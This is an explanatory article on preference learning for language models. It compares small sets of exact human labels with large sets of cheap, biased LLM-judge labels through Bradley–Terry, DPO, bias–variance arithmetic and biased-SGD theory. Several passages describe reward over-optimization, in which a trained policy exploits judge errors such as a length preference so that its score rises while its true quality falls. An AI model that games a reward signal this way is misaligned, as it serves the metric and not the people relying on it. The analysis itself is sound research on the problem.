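# Trading Exact Feedback for Abundant Approximate Feedback in Policy Optimization

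## Exact and approximate feedback in preference learning

Preference learning trains a model on judgments about which of two outputs is better. Developers of language models rely on it because most people can compare two answers far more easily than they can write an ideal one. The judgments can come from a slow, expensive source, such as a lawyer who reads both drafts closely, or from a fast, cheap one, such as another language model. An *exact label* is a judgment that the developer treats as the target. A *judge label* is a cheap approximation of an exact label, produced by a *judge*, which may be a language model, an incomplete software test, or a person in a hurry. A model may learn much more from a large set of judge labels than from a small set of exact ones, but it may also learn less, because judges make mistakes and repeat some of them.

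### From comparisons to a trained policy

Training changes the *policy*, a rule π(y | x) that assigns a probability to every possible answer y for each prompt x. A language model is a policy in this sense. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of a pairwise comparison from the public PRISM dataset. Two models are asked who the South African president is. One answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the human rater prefers that answer. The record contains the prompt, both answers and the rater's choice, but no score for either answer.

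The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such records into scores. It assumes that each answer has a hidden quality r, its reward, and that the chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two options with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the option with the higher reward wins about 73% of comparisons, and if they differ by 2, it wins about 88%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward.

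A *reward model* is a network that estimates r. Developers usually take a language model, replace its output layer with one that emits a single number, and fit it by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the recorded comparisons. The result can score answers that nobody has compared. The last stage then trains the policy to score well without straying too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

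$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here π_ref is the reference policy, normally the model before this stage of training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers sampled from the new policy π. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as they move apart. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. The penalty is included because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and because the policy otherwise tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

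This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, rewrite the objective as β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is best when π equals π*. The formula repays some arithmetic. Take two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards one unit apart. At β = 1 the trained policy gives the better one 2.7 times as often as the other; at β = 0.1, about 22,000 times as often. Errors grow in the same way. If the reward model overrates an answer by δ, training inflates that answer's odds by a factor of exp(δ/β), which is why a judge's mistake can be harmless under light training and lead to over-optimization (a rising score with falling quality) under heavy training.

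Developers have several ways to pursue this objective or something near it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Solving the formula above for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term in Z(x). That term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the developer can fit the policy directly to the comparisons, as a classifier. Best-of-n selection involves no training. The system draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, did this with n = 4 and GPT-5 as the judge. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) draws a group of answers to each prompt, scores them all, and raises the probability of those above the group's average while lowering the rest.

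### Bias and variance

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new policy's answers beat the old policy's, and the true rate by the developer's own standard is 60%. The judge favors long answers and the new policy writes longer ones, so over unlimited prompts the judge would pick the new policy 68% of the time. This 8-point gap is the judge's *bias*. The win rate in any finite batch of labels also varies around its long-run average, and *variance* measures that spread. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of independent labels. The expected squared error of the measured win rate is the squared bias plus the variance.

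| Labels | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 exact | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 100 judge | 8 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| 10,000 judge | 8 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| 1,000,000 judge | 8 | 0.05 | 8.0 |

With this judge's bias of 8 points, a hundred exact labels give a smaller error than a million judge labels. If the bias were 2 points, ten thousand judge labels would have an error of about 2.1 points, well below that of the hundred exact labels. The break-even bias, at which these two sets of labels have equal error, lies between 2 and 8 points.

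In that example, each label came from a new prompt. Asking the judge again about the *same* pair helps even less. Verdicts do vary somewhat from run to run, and *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) cites measurements in which GPT-4o contradicted itself even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove random sampling. Repeating the question averages out this variation but doesn't correct errors the judge makes about the pair every time.

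Polling the same judge repeatedly adds little information when its errors are correlated across votes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) polled each judge several times on LLMBar, a test that pairs good answers with attractive bad ones, and estimated the correlation ρ between the errors of separate votes. It was 0.94–0.97 for judges from the Qwen3 family and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. K votes with correlation ρ carry as much information as K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent votes, so five votes from a Qwen3 judge carry about as much as 1.04 independent votes, and five from a MiniMax judge about as much as 1.3. A formula that assumed independence mispredicted the accuracy of the combined votes on LLMBar by a median of 7.8 points, while one that included the correlation was off by 0.8. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) found a similarly small benefit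 with Google's PaLM 2 in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, where averaging 4 or 16 sampled verdicts per pair changed agreement with human raters by at most 0.4 points.

### Random flips and systematic errors

Suppose a judge identifies the better answer but reports the opposite verdict with probability ε, regardless of what the answers contain. If answer A should win with probability p, it wins in the recorded labels with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p. This moves every preference toward an even split but preserves the order of the answers as long as ε is below one half. A developer who knows ε can also correct for this shift. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) does so for DPO by taking (1 − ε) times the loss on the recorded label, subtracting ε times the loss on the reversed label, and dividing by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.5, the divisor is zero and the labels contain no information about which answer is better.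 Below that, the corrected estimate has higher variance than one from exact labels. For closely matched answers, a flip rate of 20% requires about 2.8 times as many labels for the same precision.

Reward models tolerate random labeling errors well. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model trained with a quarter of its labels replaced by random ones scored 80.4% on RewardBench, close to its score without added noise. The score fell to 75.7% with half the labels random and to 53.2%, roughly chance, with all of them random.

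Systematic errors are worse than random ones because they consistently follow some feature of the answers, so a reward model trained on them learns to treat that feature as quality. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe three biases that researchers still test for. LLM judges can favor answers in a certain position in the prompt, longer answers, and answers they wrote themselves. When the researchers padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list already in the answer, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%.

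The pattern has since shifted. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five later models, among them Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found formatting to be the largest problem. Four of the five chose markdown over plain prose with the same content 73–97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators on the same 30 pairs. Llama 3.3 and both Gemini models favored longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored shorter ones. Soumik calls position bias negligible, which seems too strong as a general conclusion. Yang and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the answers. The two results are compatible because Soumik's score measures the net preference for one position when the answers are identical, so reversals toward the first position cancel reversals toward the second.

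Position bias is the easiest of these errors to tolerate. If the developer shuffles the order of the answers, the better one lands in the favored slot half the time, so the bias acts much like random label flips. Shuffling doesn't remove length and style biases, because length and style are properties of the answer itself.

Self-preference is harder to measure, since a model may rank its own answer first simply because the answer is good. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, controlled for this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practicing physicians, and then each ranked all eight unsigned answers to every question. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did, and the difference was in this direction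 for all eight. However, the study compared each judge with other models rather than with doctors. A model with a mistaken medical belief would include it in its answer and then endorse it when ranking, which would produce the same gap without any preference for its own style. The distinction hardly matters for training, since averaging removes neither error. By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports raw gaps between models' ratings of their own and others' work that ranged from +1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for a small Qwen model, and the apparent self-preference vanished under controls. A developer cannot assume that the bias will have the same size, or even the same sign, from one task to another.

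### Exact relative to what?

A label counts as exact only relative to a target the developer chooses, such as one trusted expert's verdict, a panel's majority verdict, the user's own choice or a machine-checked proof. Defining exactness this way causes few problems for proofs, but it hides a lot of disagreement about preferences.

Professionals who graded work in their own occupation for GDPval agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time (Patwardhan and colleagues). In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practicing lawyers compared drafts of legal work. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others in 66.2% of cases, although they mostly saw different versions of the drafts, which probably lowers the figure. Zheng and colleagues (2023) found 81% agreement among humans on general chat questions when ties were excluded.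 Counting ties can lower agreement. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements among five annotators were between a tie and a definite choice, and annotators agreed well when both picked a side.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a medical answer met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Most of the variance in the labels was specific to the particular case, and the disagreements clustered on borderline answers. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance, so replacing harsh or lenient graders would remove little of the disagreement.

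People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they favored the same answer in 68% of them (74% when they had first called one answer "much" better, 59% when they had called it "slightly" better). If each person had a stable preference and made independent errors at a constant rate, 68% would correspond to an error rate of 20%. Even a perfect judge would then match a single human label only 80% of the time. The sample is tiny, but part of the shortfall in any agreement figure comes from inconsistency in the human labels.

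Some of the disagreement among annotators reflects different preferences rather than error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives the example of a prompt asking whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One annotator preferred the flat "no", and another preferred the answer that called the question open. Bradley–Terry with a single r treats such a split as noise around one true preference. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives an estimate that 39% of the human labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset, are noise, but an algorithm produced that figure and may well have counted differences of taste as mistakes.

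Human labels can carry bias too. About 66% of the JudgmentBench lawyers' above-chance preference for the better drafts was associated with length, and Yang and colleagues could not tell how much of that reflected a bias toward long documents rather than the thoroughness that legal work demands. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions might push many raters in the same direction at once. They have no data for this hypothesis yet, but the statistical reasoning is sound, because independent lapses average out across raters and a shared shift does not. For the same reason, experts and model judges are not interchangeable even when their agreement rates are similar, since repeated runs of one model share nearly all their quirks while different experts have different ones.

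### What labels cost

The main appeal of model judges is that they cost less than human annotators. Lee and colleagues estimated the costs at 2023 rates, and two other studies also compare human and model labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares them for detecting hate speech in TikTok comments, and *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) compares them for ranking applications to use scientific instruments.

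| Task | Human label (US dollars) | Judge label (US dollars) | Human cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two summaries (Lee and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.06 | 11 |
| Classifying a comment (*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*) | 0.083 | 0.001 | about 77 |
| Ranking 30 to 70 proposals (*LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*) | 54.90 per review | 0.0046 per comparison | 346 to 823 for the whole ranking |

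The price gap is wider when labels require experts. Lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison in JudgmentBench. Yang and colleagues valued that time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on the lawyer, so a label cost about $4 or $32. A GDPval comparison took an expert more than an hour. Soumik's judges, working on much shorter texts, cost between 0.1 and 1.5 cents per judgment.

A developer with a fixed budget might choose between a thousand careful labels and several hundred thousand quick ones. With that many quick labels, random error nearly disappears, but any bias in the judge remains. How much harm that bias does depends on how far training will push the policy toward high scores, so the developer should consider both the budget and the planned amount of training when deciding which labels to buy.

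## Working out when many biased labels beat few exact ones

The choice is easiest to work out for a single number, such as the rate p at which a new policy's answers beat the old policy's. Let σ² be the variance of one label. For a win-or-loss verdict this is p(1 − p), or 0.25 when the policies are evenly matched. The average of n exact labels has an expected squared error of σ²/n. If judge labels vary about as much as exact ones, the average of N judge labels has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/N, where b is the judge's bias in the win rate. The two errors are equal at the break-even bias b*:

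$$b_*^2 = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

Judge labels give a smaller error than exact labels when |b| < b*, and a larger one when |b| > b*. For the earlier choice between 100 exact labels and 10,000 judge labels, b* is about 4.9 points.

### How much bias a budget can tolerate

Suppose a developer has $10,000, an exact label costs $10 and a judge label costs 5 cents. The developer can buy 1,000 exact labels or 200,000 judge labels, and with σ² = 0.25 the break-even bias is about 1.6 percentage points. With only $100, the developer could buy 10 exact labels or 2,000 judge labels, and the break-even bias would be about 16 percentage points.

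| Budget | Exact labels | Judge labels | Break-even bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 | 2,000 | 15.8 |
| $1,000 | 100 | 20,000 | 5.0 |
| $10,000 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 1.6 |
| $100,000 | 10,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.5 |

The larger the budget, the less bias is tolerable, because extra money keeps improving the exact estimate but soon stops improving the judge's. Writing B for the budget and c for the two prices makes the dependence explicit:

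$$b_* = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{exact}} - c_{\text{judge}}}{B}}$$

A hundredfold increase in the budget cuts the tolerable bias tenfold. The judge's price hardly matters once it is far below the price of an exact label. With a $10,000 budget, a free judge would raise the break-even bias only from 1.577 to 1.581 points, and a price of $1 a label would lower it only to 1.5. A developer with this budget is therefore better off with a $1 judge whose bias is 1 point than a 5-cent judge whose bias is 3 points. Their typical errors would be 1.1 and 3.0 points, compared with 1.6 for exact labels.

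The same arithmetic limits how many exact labels a judge can replace. *Missing data as data*, an article on self-reported data, defines the effective sample size of a biased dataset as the size of a random sample with the same mean squared error. For a judge with bias b, this size cannot exceed σ²/b², however many labels the developer buys. A judge with an 8-point bias can replace at most 39 exact labels, and one with a 2-point bias at most 625.

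This ceiling has limited the accuracy of large surveys. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of vaccine uptake in India in 2021 with official records. The larger survey had a median of 25,000 respondents and an average error of 37%, while the smaller had 2,700 respondents and an average error of 14%. If those errors are in percentage points, the larger survey was about as accurate as a random sample of two people.

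A biased source easily beats a handful of exact labels. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) examines a task in which GPT models estimate what share of a demographic group would find a text toxic. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of 3 to 5 direct human labels. The standard error of an average of yes-or-no labels can be as high as 29 points with three labels and 22 with five, so a model estimate could be far off and still be more accurate.

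In these formulas, b is the judge's net error in the win rate, which can be small even when the judge is often wrong. Suppose the true win rate is 60% and a judge labels 20% of wins as losses and 30% of losses as wins. It is wrong on 24% of prompts, but its errors cancel (12 points each way), so b is zero. A second judge labels every win correctly and only 10% of losses as wins. It is right on 96% of prompts but overstates the win rate by 4 points, so at $10,000 its estimate is worse than the one from exact labels, while the first judge's is much better. The first judge's errors cancel only when the true win rate is 60%. If that rate rises to 70%, the judge will report 65%.

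The examples in a judge's prompt can push b far past the break-even. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports tests of a judge that accepted or rejected answers after reading a few labeled examples. When most of those examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate differed from human consensus by 29.5 points on NExT-QA and 19.5 on MSVD-QA, two video question-answering benchmarks. With that much bias, an unlimited number of verdicts is worth about three exact labels on NExT-QA and seven on MSVD-QA. Examples that were mostly rejections caused no matching drop, so a developer could not cancel the inflation by averaging over prompts skewed each way, but balancing the examples within each prompt did remove it.

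Buying both biased and exact labels is often better than buying only one kind. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) identifies conditions under which an LLM judge corrected with some exact labels gives a lower-variance estimate than exact labels alone.

### Random flips cost labels, not accuracy

More labels can make up for random flips. By the earlier formula, a flip rate of ε turns a true win rate p into a recorded rate q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

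$$q - \tfrac12 = J\,(p - \tfrac12), \qquad J = 1 - 2\varepsilon$$

J is Youden's index, the rate at which the judge accepts good answers (here 1 − ε) minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones (ε). Because J is positive for any ε below one half, the better policy still scores higher. A developer who wants to recover p can subtract ε from the recorded rate and divide by J. Dividing by J multiplies the variance by 1/J², and near even odds the number of labels must grow by the same factor. At 40% flips, J is 0.2 and the factor is 25. A true win rate of 60% then appears as 52%. A 60% rate is two standard errors above an even split with 100 exact labels, but a 52% rate needs 2,500 noisy labels to be that far above it.

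Lopsided comparisons need more noisy labels to match each exact one, because flips also increase the variance of each label. With a true win rate of 90% and 20% of labels flipped, matching one exact label takes 5.9 noisy ones, compared with 2.8 near even odds.

At the prices in the example, the developer gets 200 judge labels for each exact one. Near even odds, a judge with purely random errors is therefore the better buy until 1/J² reaches 200, at a flip rate of about 46%. This threshold is the same for every budget, whereas the tolerance for bias shrinks as the budget grows. The threshold does assume that ε is known. At a 40% flip rate and a true win rate of 60%, misjudging ε by one point biases the corrected estimate by about one point. A developer can estimate both ε and b from a small exact sample. If the errors really are random, neither correction is needed to learn which policy is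 better.

The difference between random and directional errors is clearest when the question is simply which answer is better. Suppose B is better than A by 0.5 units of reward, so exact labels favor B 62% of the time. A judge with 40% random flips favors B 52% of the time. A third source of labels adds 0.8 units to A because A is longer, and so favors B only 43% of the time. If each label comes from a new prompt with the same gap, the majority verdict is correct with roughly these probabilities:

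| Labels | Exact | 40% random flips | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 69% | 7% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 94% | under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

More labels rescue the judge with random flips and make the length-biased one more reliably wrong.

### Which reward errors change the policy

Training usually relies on a fitted reward for every possible answer, not one win rate, and some errors in that reward have no effect. The error e(x, y) is the fitted reward minus the true one. In the closed-form solution for the KL-penalized objective, the trained policy equals the ideal policy multiplied by exp(e/β), rescaled so that the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. If e is the same for every answer to a prompt, the rescaling removes it. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards differing only by such a prompt-dependent constant produce the same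 preferences and the same optimal policy. For example, if a judge scores every answer to a medical question too low by the same amount, the trained policy doesn't change.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) list the harmless changes for tasks with many steps in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. One of them, potential shaping, adds reward when the agent moves to a state with a higher "potential" and subtracts reward when it moves to a lower one. In the discounted total, these changes cancel except for a term fixed by the starting state, so the best policy stays the same.

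Multiplying every reward by a constant c has the same effect as dividing β by c, so a developer who tunes β against exact evaluations can correct for a scaling error in the rewards without noticing it.

Other distortions change the sizes of the gaps between answers but keep their order. Best-of-n selection is immune to them, since it needs only the top-scoring answer, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues for making correct order, rather than accurate win probabilities, the goal of reward modeling. For the KL-penalized policy, the guarantee is weaker. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that a reward with the right order always yields a policy better than the reference policy. The reason is visible in a short identity. For a single prompt, with r̂ as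 the fitted reward,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(r,\; e^{\hat r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\hat r/\beta}\right]}$$

If r̂ rises whenever r does, the covariance is positive and training improves on the reference policy. But the trained policy can still be well short of the best one.

Uncorrected random label flips shrink the reward gaps that DPO learns. *ROPO* (2024) proves that the best DPO fit to flipped labels reproduces the recorded preference probabilities, which are closer to one half than the true ones. At 20% flips, a 90% preference becomes 74% and a 99% preference becomes 79%. The corresponding reward gaps shrink from 2.2 and 4.6 to 1.0 and 1.3, and no gap can exceed 1.4. The order survives, but the policy can barely distinguish a good answer from an outstanding one. Lowering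 β would not fully repair this, because large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones.

Some randomness in the labels is useful. Skalse and colleagues show that perfectly consistent comparisons reveal little beyond the order of the rewards, while comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise also reveal how far apart the rewards are. For example, if an annotator picks A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time, C's reward is about twice as far below A's as B's is. These gaps can be recovered only if the noise has the assumed form, and extra label flips change that form.

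Errors that put answers in the wrong order can make training harmful, depending on which answers they affect. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyze this for policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They find that high scores for bad answers are dangerous, but that errors usually do little harm when the wrong score is still below the policy's average or when the policy almost never produces the answer.

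The reassurance about improbable answers holds only for limited training. In the bound Shang and colleagues prove, the initial probability that counts as negligible shrinks exponentially with training time. The closed-form policy behaves similarly as β decreases. Suppose the reference policy gives a bad answer one time in a million, the reward model overrates it by 5, and all other answers have equal scores. The trained policy gives that answer about 0.015% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 0.25.

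### Biased ratings against comparisons

*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines whether comparisons are better than numerical ratings when raters are biased. In its model, a rater reports a noisy version of h(r), where r is the true reward and h is an increasing function. The main example is h(r) = r². Two answers with rewards of 0 and 0.1 then get average ratings of 0 and 0.01. The gap is a tenth of its true size, so detecting it takes a hundred times as many ratings at the same noise level.

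In this example, the gap between the learned policy and the best one can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/4), even when the data cover every option. For unbiased Bradley–Terry comparisons, it shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. At these rates, halving the gap takes 16 times as many ratings but only four times as many comparisons. Ji and colleagues also construct a problem with patchier data in which a standard cautious algorithm using ratings never closes the gap, because it misestimates the noise in the ratings of rarely tried options. The algorithm avoids this failure if it is given the shape of that noise.

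Comparisons lose their advantage over ratings when both carry the same bias. Ji and colleagues replaced r with h(r) in the Bradley–Terry formula and found that, for a choice between two options, ratings needed fewer labels than comparisons whenever the variance of the rating noise was at most 4. Average ratings in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so a variance of 4 would be very large, and ratings would need fewer labels in almost any realistic case. The researchers infer from the practical success of preference training that comparisons must carry less bias. This is plausible for human labelers, but it is a weak reason to trust an LLM judge, whose length and formatting biases also affect comparisons.

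The model also leaves out biases such as a preference for longer answers. Because h depends only on the true reward and always increases with it, the better answer always gets the higher average rating. A bias that preserves this order slows learning, but enough well-spread data overcomes it. A judge that rewards length can give the worse answer the higher average rating, and more labels don't correct that.

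### Guarantees for noisy preference labels

Theorems on noisy preferences confirm that the 1/J² increase in the number of labels needed applies to training a policy as well as to estimating a single win rate. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) show in *Provably Robust DPO* that a DPO loss corrected for the flip rate ε needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as ordinary DPO on clean labels. They assume that ε is known and constant, that the policy has a simple log-linear form, and that the starting policy's answers are varied enough to cover the features that matter.

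They trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons after flipping 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, compared with 0.99 on clean labels. The corrected loss also reached 0.99. The researchers had already removed pairs with nearly equal rewards, which made the test easier.

Nishimori and colleagues found that flipped labels did only modest harm, even without a correction. They trained Llama-3.2 3B with DPO on 20,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH dataset and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with reference answers. The win rate fell from 84.5% with no added flips to 79.6% with 40% of the labels flipped. By the 1/J² rule, 20,000 labels with that flip rate carry about as much information as 800 labels with no flips. Either most of the benefit comes from the first several hundred labels, or much of the win rate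 came from an earlier stage of training, in which the model learned to imitate the preferred answers.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, explain why some tasks tolerate more noise than others. Their theory covers DPO and two related losses after a limited number of training steps. They model the examples as two clusters in the network's internal representation, one for each correct verdict. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the trained model misorders almost no new pairs until the flip rate ε nears one half. Otherwise, the required number of labels grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), up to logarithmic factors, where γ measures how tight the clusters are. Halving γ therefore requires at least four times as many labels, in addition to the increase caused by flips. Consistent with this, in tests with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy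 withstood higher flip rates on a dataset with well-separated clusters than on one where they were closer together.

Bradley–Terry noise is milder than uniform flipping because it mostly reverses labels on pairs of nearly equal quality, where a mistake matters little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that true reward grew with the number of comparisons in the same pattern with or without this noise.

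Noise is harmless in the flip theorems mainly because they assume that the chance of a flip doesn't depend on what the answers contain. Nishimori and colleagues relax this assumption slightly by letting the flip rate depend on whether the better answer comes first or second. They show that this reduces to symmetric flipping at an average rate, so a developer can tolerate position bias. But their theorem doesn't cover another example they give, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3's. The theorem requires flip rates below one half, and this annotator reverses every pair in which GPT-3 did better. The reward model can also learn to reward GPT-4's style. A policy trained on these labels has an error floor that more labels from the same annotator won't lower.

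## How biased gradients limit what training can reach

Stochastic approximation, the theory of optimizing from noisy measurements, shows how high such an error floor is. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro founded the subject in 1951 with a method for finding the root of a function when every measurement of it contains random error. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains nearly all neural networks, descends from their method. It lowers a loss f, which for a policy is the negative of the expected reward, by repeating the update

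$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\, g_t, \qquad g_t = \nabla f(x_t) + b + n_t$$

Here x stands for the model's parameters and η for the step size. The measured gradient g is the sum of the true gradient, a bias b, and noise n that averages to zero. The bias b is now an error in the size and direction of an update, rather than in a win rate as in the last section.

Robbins and Monro shrank the steps over time according to two conditions. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that training can move the parameters any distance, and their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the noise dies out. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both conditions, but shrinking the steps this way does not reduce the bias b.

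### A quadratic example

The effect of b is easiest to see with one parameter and the loss f(x) = μx²/2, whose optimum is at zero. The curvature μ sets how steeply the loss rises on either side. The true gradient is μx, so each update gives

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta\mu)\,x_t - \eta\,(b + n_t)$$

The noise averages out of the mean position, which stops moving when μx = −b, at x = −b/μ. The variance takes one more step to find. Each update multiplies the existing variance by (1 − ημ)² and adds η²σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. The two effects balance at ησ²/(μ(2 − ημ)), provided that ημ is below 2. After long training, the expected squared distance from the optimum is therefore

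$$\mathbb{E}[x^2] = \frac{b^2}{\mu^2} + \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{\mu\,(2-\eta\mu)}$$

More labels per update reduce σ², and smaller steps reduce η. Both shrink the second term and leave the first unchanged.

Suppose μ = 1 and, as before, one exact label costs as much as 200 judge labels. Each update can then use either one exact label, with noise variance 1, or the average of 200 judge labels, with noise variance 1/200.

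| Step size η | Updates to cover 99% of the starting distance | Typical final distance, exact labels | Typical final distance, judge labels with no bias | Break-even bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 0.23 | 0.016 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 459 | 0.071 | 0.005 | 0.071 |
| 0.001 | 4,603 | 0.022 | 0.0016 | 0.022 |

At a step size of η = 0.1, training with a judge whose bias is 0.1 leaves the parameter 0.10 from the optimum, while training with exact labels leaves it 0.23 away. At η = 0.01, the judge still leaves it 0.10 away, but exact labels leave it only 0.07 away. Longer training with smaller steps favors exact labels because it averages out noise, their only source of error.

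With Robbins and Monro's shrinking steps, the example reduces to the static problem of the last section. If the step at update t is 1/(μt), the parameter after T updates equals the average of the errors divided by −μ. Its expected squared distance from the optimum is (b² + σ²/T)/μ². With one label per update, n exact labels and N judge labels give the same expected squared distance when b = σ√(1/n − 1/N), which is the same formula as for estimating a win rate.

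The effect of a biased gradient also depends on the curvature μ. A gradient bias of 0.05 moves the parameter by 0.05 when μ = 1 and by 5 when μ = 0.01. The resulting excess loss, b²/(2μ), rises from 0.00125 to 0.125. A fixed bias therefore does the most harm in directions where the true loss hardly changes, because the parameter has to move far before the true gradient cancels the bias.

For example, suppose the quality of a model's answers is highest at 300 words and falls by half a point at 200 or 400, following a quadratic with μ = 0.0001. If a judge adds 0.005 points per word, its gradient is biased by that amount, and training on its scores settles at 350 words. Compared with 300-word answers, the judge's score is 0.125 points higher and true quality is 0.125 points lower. If the policy starts at 200 words and each update covers a tenth of the remaining distance to 350, it passes 300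 words after about ten updates and then gets worse. A policy that starts at 450 words improves throughout but never gets below 350. Whether stopping early helps therefore depends on which side of the optimum training starts.

### Which biases leave a floor

Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, extend this analysis to any smooth loss, convex or not. They let the bias vary with x and limit its size by

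$$\|b(x)\|^2 \le m\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 + \zeta^2, \qquad 0 \le m < 1$$

The first term covers bias that is proportional to the gradient and so disappears where the gradient does. The second covers bias that may persist everywhere. If the noise has variance σ², the squared gradient averaged over T updates is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-m}\left(\frac{2F_0}{\eta T} + \eta L \sigma^2 + \zeta^2\right)$$

where F₀ is the starting loss minus the lowest possible loss and L limits how fast the gradient can change. Longer training shrinks the first term and smaller steps shrink the second. What remains is the error floor, ζ²/(1 − m). A finite number of updates is enough to get near it, after which further training on the same feedback gains almost nothing. The floor is not an artifact of a loose proof, because Ajalloeian and Stich construct a biased gradient for which training can stop only at points where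 the squared gradient equals ζ²/(1 − m).

The bound is on the gradient, which is easier to analyze than the loss but matters less to a developer. It implies a bound on the loss under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient norm to be at least 2μ times the excess loss. The floor on the excess loss is then ζ²/(2μ(1 − m)). The quadratic example reaches this floor, with ζ = b and m = 0.

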